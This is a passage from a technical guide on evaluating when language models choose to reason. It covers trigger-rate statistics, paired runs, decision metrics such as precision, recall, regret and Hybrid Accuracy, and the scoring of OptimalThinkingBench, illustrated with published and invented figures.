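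Differences in token use between models also vary by domain. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models generally used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, but up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions. A comparison based only on mathematics would have missed the largest gap.

To measure the effect of an effort setting, evaluators need to run the same requests at every level. In ordinary logs, people may choose high effort because a request is hard, so a higher trigger rate at high effort can reflect the requests as well as the setting. Plotting trigger rate against difficulty for each level then shows whether extra effort adds reasoning everywhere or mainly on the hard requests.

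### Choosing the requests

A model's trigger rate can vary greatly with the mix of requests. One of the models that Lou and colleagues trained reasoned on 53.3 per cent of items across 15 benchmarks. On a sample of real traffic from ByteDance's users, the same model reasoned on 12.5 per cent of requests from PCs and 3.18 per cent from mobile devices. Using the benchmark rate to predict how often the model would reason on mobile would have given a figure almost 17 times too high.

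If an evaluator knows the trigger rate for each type of request and how common each type is, the overall rate is a weighted average:

*f* = Σ (share of requests of this type × trigger rate for this type)

Suppose a model reasons on 10 per cent of easy requests and 90 per cent of hard ones. Its trigger rate is 50 per cent on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but 14 per cent in a product where 95 per cent of requests are easy, even though it treats easy and hard requests the same way in both.

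The same issue arises when combining benchmarks. Averaging the three skip ratios of Xu and colleagues' larger model gives 33 per cent, but pooling all the problems gives about 70 per cent, because MATH500 has 500 problems and each AIME set has 30. Both are correct, the first weighting benchmarks equally and the second weighting problems equally, but neither estimates how often the model would skip reasoning in a real product. The evaluator needs a random sample of the product's traffic, or weights taken from it, to estimate that.

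### Repeated runs and dependent turns

A model can reason about a problem on one run and skip reasoning on the next. Shim and colleagues ran a model trained with AdaptThink, an earlier method, five times on the 30 problems of AIME24. It skipped reasoning on an average of 48.0 per cent of the problems, with a standard deviation of 11.7 percentage points between runs. Tossing a coin for each problem would give a standard deviation of about 9 points. Five runs give only a rough estimate, but the model seems to have no firm policy on many of these problems. On GSM-Plus, a set of about 9,000 easier problems, the standard deviation was only 0.1 points.

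Xu and colleagues also tested AdaptThink, on a different model of the same size, and found a skip ratio of 4.2 per cent on AIME24. A skip ratio therefore describes one trained model and can't be predicted from the training method alone.

More runs help, but only up to a point. If each of *N* items has its own probability *p* of triggering reasoning and the evaluator runs each item *K* times, then

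variance of the trigger rate = (variance of *p* between items) / *N* + (average of *p*(1 − *p*)) / (*N* × *K*)

Extra runs shrink only the part of the formula that contains *K*. Xu and colleagues averaged 32 runs on each AIME set and 4 on MATH500. The additional runs make the AIME figures steadier, but each AIME set has only 30 problems, which is still a small sample of competition mathematics.

Repeated runs of a question don't count as new questions. Following the statistician Miller, *GYROval* (2026) recommends averaging the runs for each question and then calculating the standard error across those averages. Treating 32 runs of 30 problems as 960 independent observations usually makes the confidence interval far too narrow.

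Turns from the same agent trajectory are related too, because they share a task, a user and a history. A common way to estimate the effect is

design effect = 1 + ρ × (average turns per trajectory − 1)

where ρ measures how similar the turns within a trajectory are. Dividing the number of turns by the design effect gives the number of independent turns that would carry the same information.

Ge and colleagues tested their models on 2,510 tool calls from 367 simulated shopping conversations, or about 6.8 calls per conversation. If the correlation between calls in the same conversation (ρ) were 0.3, a value invented for illustration, the design effect would be 2.75 and the calls would give about as much information as 912 independent calls. For a trigger rate of 50 per cent, the 95 per cent interval would widen from ±2.0 to ±3.2 percentage points.

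An evaluator can also calculate the correction directly from the log. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out Miller's formula, which for a trigger rate becomes

SE² = SE₀² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*r*ᵢ − *f*)(*r*ⱼ − *f*)

*n* is the number of turns, SE₀ is the standard error calculated as if turns were independent, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different turns *i* and *j* in the same trajectory. If some trajectories contain a lot of reasoning and others very little, most of these products are positive and the standard error rises.

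Correcting for dependence between steps can also reduce the estimated uncertainty. If an agent reasons on exactly one of twenty steps in every trajectory, the trigger rate is the same whichever trajectories the evaluator samples, so treating the steps as independent would overstate the uncertainty. This could realistically happen with Claude, which tends to reason mainly after new user input.

Resampling handles both cases without a formula. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, draws whole clusters at random. For trajectories, this means drawing 367 conversations with replacement, keeping every turn in each, calculating the trigger rate, and repeating this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of these rates form the interval.

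The right cluster depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to. Ge and colleagues' conversations cover only 48 tasks, so an evaluator making a claim about new tasks should treat each task as a cluster. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for standard corrections, which tend to underestimate the error when there are fewer.

### Accuracy in the mode the model chose

When a model chooses whether to reason, comparing the accuracy of its answers with and without reasoning does not show which mode is better, because the problems in each group can differ in difficulty. Xu and colleagues found that their adaptive model's direct-mode answers were consistently more accurate than its thinking-mode answers, but the model tended to choose direct mode for the easier problems. They took the difference in accuracy as a sign that the model had learned to pick a suitable mode.

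Their own results for versions of the 7-billion-parameter model that always use one mode point the other way:

| Accuracy | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always thinking | 90.6% | 65.6% | 59.3% |
| Always direct | 75.1% | 25.5% | 20.2% |
| Adaptive | 92.4% | 69.2% | 64.6% |

When both versions had to answer every problem, the thinking version scored higher on all three benchmarks, by about 40 points on AIME24. The adaptive model scored higher still, but its reinforcement learning may have improved its answers as well as its choice of mode.

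Thinking mode can have lower logged accuracy than direct mode even when it is better on every type of problem, because the model uses it on harder problems. Suppose a model receives 80 easy problems and 20 hard ones. It would solve 76 of the easy problems and 4 of the hard ones in direct mode, and 78 and 12 in thinking mode. If it uses direct mode for the easy problems and thinking mode for the hard ones, its logged accuracy will be 95 per cent in direct mode and 60 per cent in thinking mode.

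That 35-point gap has two parts:

- On the easy problems, direct mode is 2.5 points worse than thinking would have been (95 against 97.5 per cent).
- In thinking mode, the model is 37.5 points more accurate on the easy problems than on the hard ones (97.5 against 60 per cent).

Only the 2.5-point loss is an effect of the mode. The rest comes from the difference between the problems.

The size and even the direction of the gap therefore depend on how a model sorts its problems. Shim and colleagues measured how often models solved problems from OlympiadBench, a set of competition questions, in at least one of three attempts. Their own model chose direct mode on 14.7 per cent of problems and solved 90.5 per cent of those, compared with 57.5 per cent of the rest. Thinkless, another adaptive model, chose direct mode on only 4 per cent and solved 59.4 per cent of those, compared with 63.6 per cent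 of the rest. Its direct answers averaged 9,785 tokens, against 6,839 for its thinking-mode responses, so they probably contained a lot of leakage.

Breaking accuracy down by difficulty level reduces the bias but does not remove it, because problems within a level still vary and the model may answer the easier ones directly. In the invented example, the log does not contain the 97.5 per cent accuracy that thinking would have achieved on the problems the model answered directly. Without that figure, the counts can show how often and where a model reasoned, but not whether the reasoning helped. Measuring it requires paired runs, in which the same model answers the same problems in both modes.

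## Deciding whether reasoning was needed

A model needed to reason on an item if reasoning improved its result by enough to justify the extra computation. A paired run tests this by comparing the model's results on the item in thinking mode and in direct mode.

### The four results of a paired run

If a grader marks each answer right or wrong, a paired run has four possible results:

| Result | What it suggests |
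|---|---|
| Both modes right | Direct mode was enough |
| Only thinking right | Reasoning helped, and was needed if it was cheap enough |
| Only direct right | Reasoning did harm |
| Neither right | Reasoning did not help, at least at this length |

In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran three open-weight models with and without chain-of-thought reasoning on about 10,000 questions from seven datasets. One question was how many guests will come to Martha's Christmas party after some fall ill and others have prior commitments. The direct answer of 25 was wrong, and the answer of 14 after reasoning was right. Another was whether a Nike shoebox is too small for a swan, and the direct answer was already correct.

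The paper gives the accuracy of each mode and of a rule that uses thinking only where the direct answer is wrong. That rule fails only where both modes fail, so the three figures are enough to calculate how common each result was:

| Share of questions | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both modes right | 49.0% | 63.7% | 53.1% |
| Only thinking right | 30.9% | 20.1% | 26.0% |
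| Only direct right | 5.1% | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| Neither right | 15.0% | 12.1% | 16.2% |

Reasoning corrected a wrong answer on between a fifth and a third of the questions and made a right answer wrong on 4 to 5 per cent.

*Beyond Correctness*, by Wang and colleagues, reports each model's average difference between the modes, which combines these gains and losses. For GPT-OSS-20B, the difference is 25.8 points, which is 30.9 points gained minus 5.1 lost. A model that gained 25.8 points and lost none would have the same average difference, but it could not improve its accuracy by choosing between modes.

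A paired run is fair only if nothing but the mode changes, and the evaluator has to decide what direct mode allows. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added an instruction such as "Answer:" so that the model would give its result without any working. Direct accuracy was very low on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, probably largely because the model couldn't show its working. A model that could write out a few steps in its answer would probably need extended reasoning less often. For a product, the right comparison is with the direct mode its users would get.

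When developers can't turn a model's thinking off, the evaluator can compare low effort with high effort, but this shows only whether the model needed more reasoning, not whether it needed any. A later section covers agent tests that remove the reasoning from a single turn.

### Putting a price on reasoning

Suppose a model succeeds on an item with probability *p*ᴛ in thinking mode and *p*ᴅ in direct mode. If a success is worth *V*, the model needed to reason when

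*V* × (*p*ᴛ − *p*ᴅ) > extra tokens × price per token + extra seconds × price per second

The extra tokens should cover the whole response, since leakage can make direct answers long too.

The same item can need reasoning in one product and not in another. In an invented example, thinking raises the success rate on an item from 70 to 80 per cent but adds 50 seconds and 5,000 tokens, which cost 20 cents at $40 per million tokens.

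| Use | Value of a success | Price of delay | Expected gain | Cost | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough draft | $1 | None | $0.10 | $0.20 | No |
| Overnight bug fix | $10 | None | $1.00 | $0.20 | Yes |
| Live customer chat | $5 | 1 cent per second | $0.50 | $0.70 | No |

The live chat would need reasoning if waiting were free.

A router can apply the same test before the model answers. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a router by Guo and colleagues that learns from the model's performance and token use with and without reasoning. It predicts the gain from reasoning on each new request and turns reasoning on only if that gain exceeds a threshold or budget. A later section covers a router experiment on the benchmark OptimalThinkingBench.

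### Scoring a model's decisions

Once the items have labels, the evaluator can compare them with what the model chose to do. Take 1,000 invented items and two new imaginary models, A and B, which would give identical answers in each mode but differ in when they reason:

| Result of the paired run | Items | A reasons on | B reasons on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both modes right | 600 | 600 | 90 |
| Only thinking right | 200 | 200 | 180 |
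| Only direct right | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Neither right | 170 | 170 | 60 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **1,000** | **340** |

Both models score 80 per cent. Model A solves the 600 items that can be solved with or without thinking and the 200 that need thinking. Model B solves the same 600, 180 of the 200, and 20 items that it would have got wrong by thinking.

If reasoning is cheap enough to be worthwhile on all 200 items that only thinking solves, four measures separate the models:

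- **Precision** is the share of the model's triggers (decisions to reason) that fell on items that needed reasoning. It is 200/1,000, or 20 per cent, for A and 180/340, or 53 per cent, for B.
- **Recall** is the share of items needing reasoning on which the model did reason. It is 100 per cent for A and 90 per cent for B.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 33 per cent for A and 67 per cent for B.
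- **Regret** is how much value the model loses compared with the oracle policy, a hypothetical rule that always picks the better mode.

The oracle policy reasons on 200 items and solves 830. To calculate regret, suppose that reasoning on an item subtracts 5 per cent of the value of a right answer. The oracle's value is then 83 − 0.05 × 20 = 82 points, A's is 80 − 0.05 × 100 = 75, and B's is 80 − 0.05 × 34 = 78.3.

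| | Oracle | Model A | Model B | Never reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83% | 80% | 80% | 63% |
| Regret if reasoning is free | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 20.0 |
| Regret at a price of 5% | 0 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 19.0 |

A and B have the same regret if we ignore the compute used for reasoning. A spoils 30 answers by reasoning, while B spoils 10 and fails to reason on 20 questions that needed it. If regret also counts compute, A is penalized for the 770 times it reasoned without changing anything.

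Precision counts all unneeded triggers equally, but regret gives more weight to the harmful ones. B's 10 harmful triggers added regret equal to the value of 10.5 right answers, while the 150 triggers that made no difference added only 7.5. Regret depends on the evaluator's choice of penalty for using reasoning, so it is best to report precision and recall as well.

Published oracles can follow different rules. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' oracle triggers reasoning whenever the direct answer is wrong, even if reasoning also fails. It would do so on 370 of the invented items, rather than 200. On their real questions, it made GPT-OSS-20B reason on 45.9 per cent, although reasoning corrected the answer on only 30.9 per cent. An oracle that triggered reasoning only when it corrected the answer could reach the same accuracy with a third fewer triggers.

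### Hybrid Accuracy

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models*, turned paired runs into a single score, Hybrid Accuracy. It works as follows:

1. The model answers each prompt *N* times in thinking mode and *N* times in direct mode.
2. A reward model, which is a model trained to rate answers, scores every response. The evaluator averages the scores for each mode.
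3. The mode with the higher average becomes the correct choice for that prompt.
4. If the averages are equal or differ by less than a set margin, the mode with the shorter response becomes the correct choice.
5. The model then chooses a mode for itself.
6. Hybrid Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the model's choice matches the correct one.

Jiang and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5 model on MATH500. They fine-tuned each model on 1.7 million examples, some with reasoning and some without, then compared three kinds of further training. Rejection sampling trains the model on its own best responses, and DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse responses. HGPO, their own reinforcement learning method, rewards the model for choosing whichever mode, reasoning or not reasoning, scores higher on average.

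| Training | Hybrid Accuracy, 1.5B | Answers right, 1.5B | Hybrid Accuracy, 7B | Answers right, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.4% | 87.8% | 34.2% | 93.6% |
| With rejection sampling | 48.1% | 82.2% | 49.7% | 87.8% |
| With DPO | 45.8% | 86.8% | 37.1% | 93.8% |
| With HGPO | 54.4% | 87.8% | 71.9% | 93.8% |

The larger DPO and HGPO models both solved 93.8 per cent of the problems, but the HGPO model picked the correct mode almost twice as often.

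The larger fine-tuned model in the table had a Hybrid Accuracy of only 34.2 per cent, below the roughly 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. Jiang and colleagues found that it reasoned at a consistently high rate on every difficulty level. If a model always reasons, its Hybrid Accuracy equals the share of prompts for which thinking is the correct choice. Direct mode was therefore probably correct on about two-thirds of the prompts, and a model that never reasoned would have scored about 66 per cent, not far below the HGPO model's 71.9. The comparison is rough, because each model's labels come from its own responses and the correct choices may differ between them.

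The 1,000 invented items show the problem more clearly. Assume that direct answers are shorter, so that every tie goes to direct mode. Thinking is then the correct choice on 200 items and direct mode on 800:

| | Model A | Model B | Never reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Accuracy | 20% | 82% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| Answers right | 80% | 80% | 63% |

A model that never reasons scores only two points below B on Hybrid Accuracy, despite solving 170 fewer items. When one mode wins on most items, always picking that mode earns a high score. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by calculating the share of correct choices separately for items where thinking should win and items where direct mode should win, then averaging the two, so any fixed choice scores 50 per cent. Evaluators who prefer Hybrid Accuracy should publish the score of the best fixed choice beside it.

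Hybrid Accuracy also counts all wrong choices equally, whether the model failed to solve the problem or merely used the longer of two successful modes. The score depends on *N* and the margin, but Jiang and colleagues report neither value for these results. In training, they used four responses per prompt, two in each mode, and a margin of 0.2.

### How many runs a label needs

One response per mode is too few to label an item reliably. Suppose a model succeeds on an item half the time, whether or not it uses reasoning. If the evaluator runs each mode once, there is a 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent chance that the model succeeds with reasoning and fails without it. The evaluator would then wrongly label the item as needing reasoning.

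More runs do not solve this if the evaluator applies the label whenever thinking is ahead. They make it worse, because exact ties become rarer. The evaluator also needs a margin. The table gives the chance of a false label on this item:

| Runs in each mode | Label if thinking is ahead at all | Label if thinking is ahead by more than 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 36% | 36% |
| 16 | 43% | 11% |
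| 32 | 45% | 5% |
| 64 | 46% | 1% |

With 32 runs in each mode and a 20-point margin, 5 per cent of such items get a false label. The same rule detects a real gain of 40 points, such as a rise from 30 to 70 per cent, about 95 per cent of the time.

Smaller gains take many more runs to detect. When success rates are near one half, an evaluator using a margin of *g*/2 needs roughly 5.4/*g*² runs in each mode to tell a gain of *g* from no gain, with about a 5 per cent chance of error either way. That is about 34 runs for a gain of 40 points, 135 for 20 points and 540 for 10 points. Items that the model almost always or almost never solves need fewer runs.

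With 1,000 items, 32 thinking runs per item and 2,000 thinking tokens per run, the reasoning alone would cost $2,560 at $40 per million tokens. An evaluator who only wants the average gain over the set needs only one run per mode, because lucky and unlucky results tend to cancel out. The 30 invented items that only direct mode solved may be partly due to luck. If all 30 come from items on which the modes are equally good, about 30 of the 200 that only thinking solved are also due to luck.

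Luck also makes an oracle look better than any real policy could be. On items where each mode succeeds half the time, an oracle that picks the better of two runs, one from each mode, will be right 75 per cent of the time, while a policy that has to choose the mode in advance can't beat 50 per cent. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, so luck may explain part of their oracle's 5-point lead over GPT-OSS-20B with thinking always on. An evaluator can avoid this bias by using half of the runs to pick the better mode for each item and the other half to score that choice.

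### Why labels belong to one model

Even a reliable label applies only to the model that produced it. Ning and colleagues ran six hybrid models on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and code, and found very different average gains from thinking:

| Model | Thinking accuracy minus direct accuracy |
|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B | +24.5 points |
| gpt-oss-20B | +11.9 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.7 points |
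| Kimi-K2.5 | +1.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −1.5 points |
| Qwen3.5-2B | −6.9 points |

Thinking slightly lowered Qwen3.5-9B's overall accuracy, but its effect varied widely between tasks. It raised accuracy from 53.3 to 70.0 per cent on AIME25 and lowered it from 35.9 to 21.6 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. An evaluator who used labels from Seed-OSS would expect Qwen to need reasoning on many items where it does better without reasoning.

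The evaluator should check how many responses hit their length limit before concluding that reasoning hurts performance. Qwen3.5-2B averaged 26,600 tokens in thinking mode, so truncated responses may partly explain why it did worse in that mode.

Further training can also change how often a model needs to reason. During reinforcement learning, Jiang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model began to reason less often on MATH500, while their 1.5-billion-parameter model began to reason more often. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the larger model knew enough to answer more of the problems directly, while the smaller one used reasoning to make up for its limits.

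The labels therefore become outdated when the developer updates the model, and they can also become outdated when the system prompt, output cap or token price changes. The evaluator can keep the items but has to repeat the paired runs. Rerunning a random sample shows how many labels have changed, but some would change by chance even with the old model, so the evaluator should also rerun the sample on that model for comparison.

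### Labels from written criteria

Paired runs take a lot of compute and require a way to score the answers, which is hard for open-ended requests. AdaCoT, the ByteDance training method introduced earlier, avoids paired runs by judging the request alone. Lou and colleagues had a 15-billion-parameter model make this judgement from the conversation and a list of criteria. A request "requires in-depth thinking" if it calls for several steps of analysis or specialised knowledge, but not if the model can answer it from memory. Lou and colleagues chose this approach partly because it is difficult to measure how much quality a subjective answer loses without reasoning.

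AdaCoT scored its decisions on a balanced test set of 1,000 everyday prompts, labelled in the same way, with the labels checked by hand. Four final versions were trained with different penalties for skipping reasoning and for overusing it. An intermediate version, trained on mathematics without a safeguard, had come to reason on almost everything.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
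| Collapsed | 50.3% | 100% | 66.9% |
| Version 1 | 97.5% | 32.2% | 48.4% |
| Version 2 | 82.3% | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| Version 3 | 87.9% | 71.6% | 78.9% |
| Version 4 | 96.3% | 37.0% | 53.5% |

The collapsed model hardly chooses at all, but it has a higher F1 than versions 1 and 4 because F1 depends on how many prompts need reasoning. A model that always reasons gets an F1 of 67 per cent if half of the prompts need it, but 33 per cent if a fifth do, as with Model A. An F1 score is hard to interpret without the score of a model that always reasons on the same set.

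Version 4 averaged 64.4 per cent on 15 benchmarks, the highest of the four versions, but it reasoned on only 37 per cent of the everyday prompts that supposedly needed it. Version 2 was much better at choosing when to reason on everyday prompts, but averaged 62.8 per cent on the benchmarks.

The precision figures also don't apply to real traffic. Version 2's results imply that it reasoned on about 17 per cent of the test prompts labelled as not needing reasoning, far above its 3.18 per cent trigger rate on ByteDance's mobile traffic. The test set must therefore contain a much larger share of borderline prompts than mobile traffic does.

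The main weakness of these labels is that they describe the request and not what the model gains by reasoning. A strong model may answer a multi-step question correctly in direct mode, but the question would still count as needing reasoning under the criteria. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that the best policy depends on the base model and needs recalibration for each new one. AdaCoT also learned from labels based on the same criteria, so a high score partly shows that it learned to apply them.

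Lou and colleagues also ran a test closer to a paired run, using a system prompt to make each version reason on every benchmark item. Version 1's average score rose from 59.7 to 64.8 per cent, and version 2's rose from 62.8 to 65.3 per cent. Both versions had therefore skipped reasoning on some items where it would have helped, but the averages do not show which ones.

### Confidence as a substitute

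A model's confidence in its direct answer is another possible shortcut. Lewis-Lim and colleagues had each model answer directly first, and then answer again with thinking if its confidence fell below a threshold. They tested four measures of confidence, none of which requires extra training:

- **Perplexity** measures how improbable the model found the tokens of its own answer.
- **Margin** is the gap in probability between the model's two likeliest predictions.
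- **P(True)** is the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true or false.
- **Verbalised confidence** is a number from 0 to 1 that the model writes after its answer.

They set each threshold on a tenth of the questions, aiming to save as many tokens as possible while staying within one percentage point of the accuracy of always thinking. They then tested it on the rest. The best measure for each model gave these results:

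| Model and measure | Questions with reasoning | Change in accuracy | Tokens saved per question | Tokens saved by never thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, margin | 68.1% | −0.8 points | 65 | 483 |
| Qwen3-32B, P(True) | 73.8% | −1.0 point | 171 | 879 |
| Qwen3-8B, P(True) | 90.8% | −0.7 points | 87 | 1,265 |

Confidence gives some indication of whether a question needs reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B reached 79.1 per cent accuracy when the margin was used to choose the 68.1 per cent of questions it reasoned on. Choosing the same share at random would have given an expected accuracy of about 72 per cent. But skipping reasoning on the other 32 per cent reduced token use by only 13 per cent, probably because the model is most confident on questions where it would have reasoned briefly.

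No measure worked well on all three models. Margin was the best for GPT-OSS-20B, but on Qwen3-32B the chosen threshold sent every question to thinking mode, so it saved nothing. P(True) was the best for Qwen3-32B but often did worse than random choice on GPT-OSS-20B. Verbalised confidence led the models to reason on at least 98.9 per cent of questions. Results also varied by task, with large savings on commonsense questions and small ones on mathematics and science.

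Most of the rule's errors were calls for reasoning that wasn't needed. With the best measure for each model, the rule caught about 95 per cent of the questions that only thinking could solve, but its precision was at most 53 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and about 30 per cent for the two Qwen models. For example, one model correctly answered that a used glass goes in the dishwasher, but its P(True) was only 0.59, so the rule made it reason anyway.

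Better confidence estimates would not fully solve the problem, because confidence measures the chance that the direct answer is right, while the need for reasoning also depends on whether reasoning would do better. A model can be rightly unsure about a question it cannot solve with or without reasoning, so reasoning would be wasted. Confidence can help a product decide when to reason, but the evaluator still needs paired runs to choose the confidence measure, set the threshold and check the result.

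### Difficulty as a substitute

When2Think, a method that trains a small model to choose between modes, illustrates the limits of using difficulty to evaluate those choices. Shim and colleagues judge them mainly by how often the model reasons at each difficulty level, how accurate it is in the modes it chooses, and how many tokens it uses. None of these measures compares both modes on the same problem.

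Reasoning more often on harder problems is a good sign, but it does not prove that the model needed to reason. Shim and colleagues also tested When2Think on questions from 13 academic disciplines. On average, it reasoned on 94.6 per cent of the easy questions and 97.1 per cent of the hard ones. In history, law, philosophy, economics and health, it reasoned on every question at every difficulty level. It may have needed to, or it may have carried over a pattern from mathematics to questions it could have answered from memory.

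They also introduce a score called Accuracy-Cost Efficiency (ACE). A wrong answer scores 0 and a correct direct answer scores 1. A correct answer with reasoning loses points if the model keeps generating tokens after the right answer first appears. For example, if the right answer first appears at token 6,000 of 10,000, the response scores 0.6.

A model therefore gets a lower ACE score if it continues after finding the answer, even if it could not have solved the problem in direct mode. A correct direct answer gets full marks, however much leaked reasoning it contains. On AIME24, When2Think solved 56.0 per cent of the problems within three attempts, and AdaptThink solved 44.7 per cent. But AdaptThink, which answered about half of the problems directly, had the higher ACE, at 40.1 per cent against 32.1 per cent for When2Think.

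Training already includes something close to paired runs. For each problem, the model generates 16 responses, each starting in thinking or direct mode with equal probability, so about eight use each mode. Repeating this on test problems with the finished model would show where reasoning raised its success rate, although eight runs per mode would be enough to reliably detect only very large gains.

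## Benchmarks that combine correct answers with the cost of reasoning

Paired runs measure the need for reasoning one question at a time, and evaluators have to repeat them for every model. It takes less work to decide in advance which questions need reasoning, give every model the same questions, and combine accuracy and token use in one score. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) does this with a benchmark in two halves. The easy half tests whether a model wastes reasoning on simple questions, and the hard half tests whether it can solve problems that seem to require reasoning.

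### How OptimalThinkingBench chose its questions

The easy half contains 1,327 general questions and 133 mathematics problems. Llama-4-Maverick, a Meta model with no thinking mode, wrote the general questions. They cover 72 subjects, from law to veterinary medicine, and the answers are numbers, choices from a list, short phrases or longer explanations. One question is how many centimetres long a 1-metre steel rod is. Llama-4-Maverick then answered each question eight times, and the researchers kept only those for which all eight answers matched the reference answer. The mathematics problems come from the two easiest levels of MATH, the collection from which MATH500 was drawn.

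Eight matching answers are good evidence that a question is easy and clear, but they all depend on how one model interprets it. Llama-4-Maverick wrote the general questions, filtered them and later graded the answers of the models under test. In one response that Aggarwal and colleagues print, a model asked which layer of the atmosphere protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation alternates between "ozone layer" and "stratosphere" and settles on the second. They count this as an error caused by overthinking, but the ozone layer is part of the stratosphere, so the question may be ambiguous. They also give a clearer example, in which a model asked who sang "Thank U, Next" names Ariana Grande early in its reasoning, continues for several paragraphs and answers Lady Gaga.

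For the hard half, the researchers started with four mathematics benchmarks and 100 puzzle types from Reasoning Gym, a program that generates puzzles and checks the solutions. They ran two models on each: Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode, and Qwen3-235B, which is about 140 times larger, in direct mode. They kept a task only if the small model beat the large one by a margin of 10 percentage points, according to the main text, or 30, according to an appendix. Eleven puzzle types passed, including mazes, Go problems, letter counting and propositional logic. The benchmark has 50 puzzles of each type and 60 problems from two 2025 mathematics contests, AIME and HMMT.

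The idea behind this filter is that a model without thinking, however large, will do worse on such tasks than a much smaller model with thinking. But in the results, Claude Sonnet 4 in direct mode solved 32.1 per cent of the hard half, more than the 29.2 per cent solved by Qwen3-1.7B in thinking mode.

### The three formulas

The first formula is accuracy under a token limit *t*. A correct answer counts only if the model used fewer than *t* thinking tokens:

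OAA(*t*) = (1/*n*) × Σ correct × [thinking tokens < *t*]

OAA stands for overthinking-adjusted accuracy, *n* is the number of questions, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Any single limit would be arbitrary, so the second formula averages over all limits from 0 to 1,000. This gives the area under the curve, or area score:

area score = (1/1000) × ∫ OAA(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1,000

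The third formula combines the area score with accuracy on the hard half, where tokens are free:

combined score = 2 × area score × hard accuracy / (area score + hard accuracy)

The integral is simpler than it looks. A correct answer that took *k* thinking tokens counts at every limit above *k* and at no limit below it. If *k* is less than 1,000, the answer counts over a fraction 1 − *k*/1000 of the range. If *k* is 1,000 or more, it never counts. The area score is therefore the mean, over all questions, of

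correct × max(0, 1 − *k*/1000)

Four invented responses show the effect:

| Response | Thinking tokens | Accuracy | Contribution to area score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Correct | 200 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Correct | 1,500 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **425** | **0.75** | **0.45** |

A correct answer loses a thousandth of its value for each of the first 1,000 thinking tokens, so it scores zero whether it took 1,500 tokens or 50,000. The average number of thinking tokens is therefore a poor guide to the area score. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 706 thinking tokens on the easy half. If every response had been that long, its area score would have been about 29 per cent. Its actual score was 71.3 per cent, so most of the responses must have been much shorter and a few much longer.

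The weighting of questions also affects the overall score. On the hard half, Aggarwal and colleagues average the puzzle and mathematics scores, so the 60 contest problems together count as much as the 550 puzzles. They seem to do the same on the easy half, where Qwen3-8B in thinking mode answered 96.3 per cent of the general questions correctly but scored 98.1 per cent overall. If all 1,460 questions had equal weight, it could have scored at most 96.6 per cent, even with every mathematics problem right.

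Each easy mathematics problem thus counts as much as ten general questions, which lowers the scores of models that reason at length on any mathematics problem. Qwen3-8B's area score was 30.5 on the general questions but 16.3 overall, which implies about 2 on the mathematics problems. If every question had equal weight, its overall score would have been about 28.

### Results for 2025 models

Aggarwal and colleagues tested 33 models, some of them in both modes. All figures in this table are percentages except the token counts:

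| Model and mode | Easy accuracy | Thinking tokens, easy half | Area score | Hard accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.5 | 235 | 78.6 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1 | 154 | 83.3 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 99.3 | 706 | 71.3 | 58.3 | 64.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, direct | 97.4 | 0 | 97.4 | 32.1 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 95.9 | 0 | 95.8 | 14.0 | 24.5 |
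| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 98.1 | 1,588 | 16.3 | 47.7 | 24.3 |

These figures date from October 2025. The ICLR 2026 abstract of *OptimalThinkingBench* still refers to 33 models, and there seem to be no published scores for models released in 2026. The results are now more useful for testing the score than for choosing a model.

Qwen3-8B has almost the same combined score in both modes because it fails most of the hard problems in direct mode and spends more than 1,500 tokens on simple questions in thinking mode. An evaluator who saw only the combined scores could not tell which fault to fix.

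A router should be able to fix both. Aggarwal and colleagues prompted an existing open-source router to label each question as simple or complex, then sent simple questions to direct mode and complex ones to thinking mode. These are the averages over four sizes of Qwen3:

| Policy | Area score | Hard accuracy | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always thinking | 17.1 | 45.9 | 24.3 |
| Always direct | 94.5 | 13.7 | 23.7 |
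| Router | 55.2 | 41.7 | 46.9 |
| Oracle | 94.5 | 45.9 | 61.2 |

The router nearly doubled the combined score and kept most of the accuracy on hard problems. Its area score is about halfway between those of the two fixed modes, which suggests that it sent roughly half of the easy problems, by weight, to thinking mode. Mathematics makes up half the weight of the easy problems, so the router may have labelled most of the simple mathematics as complex.

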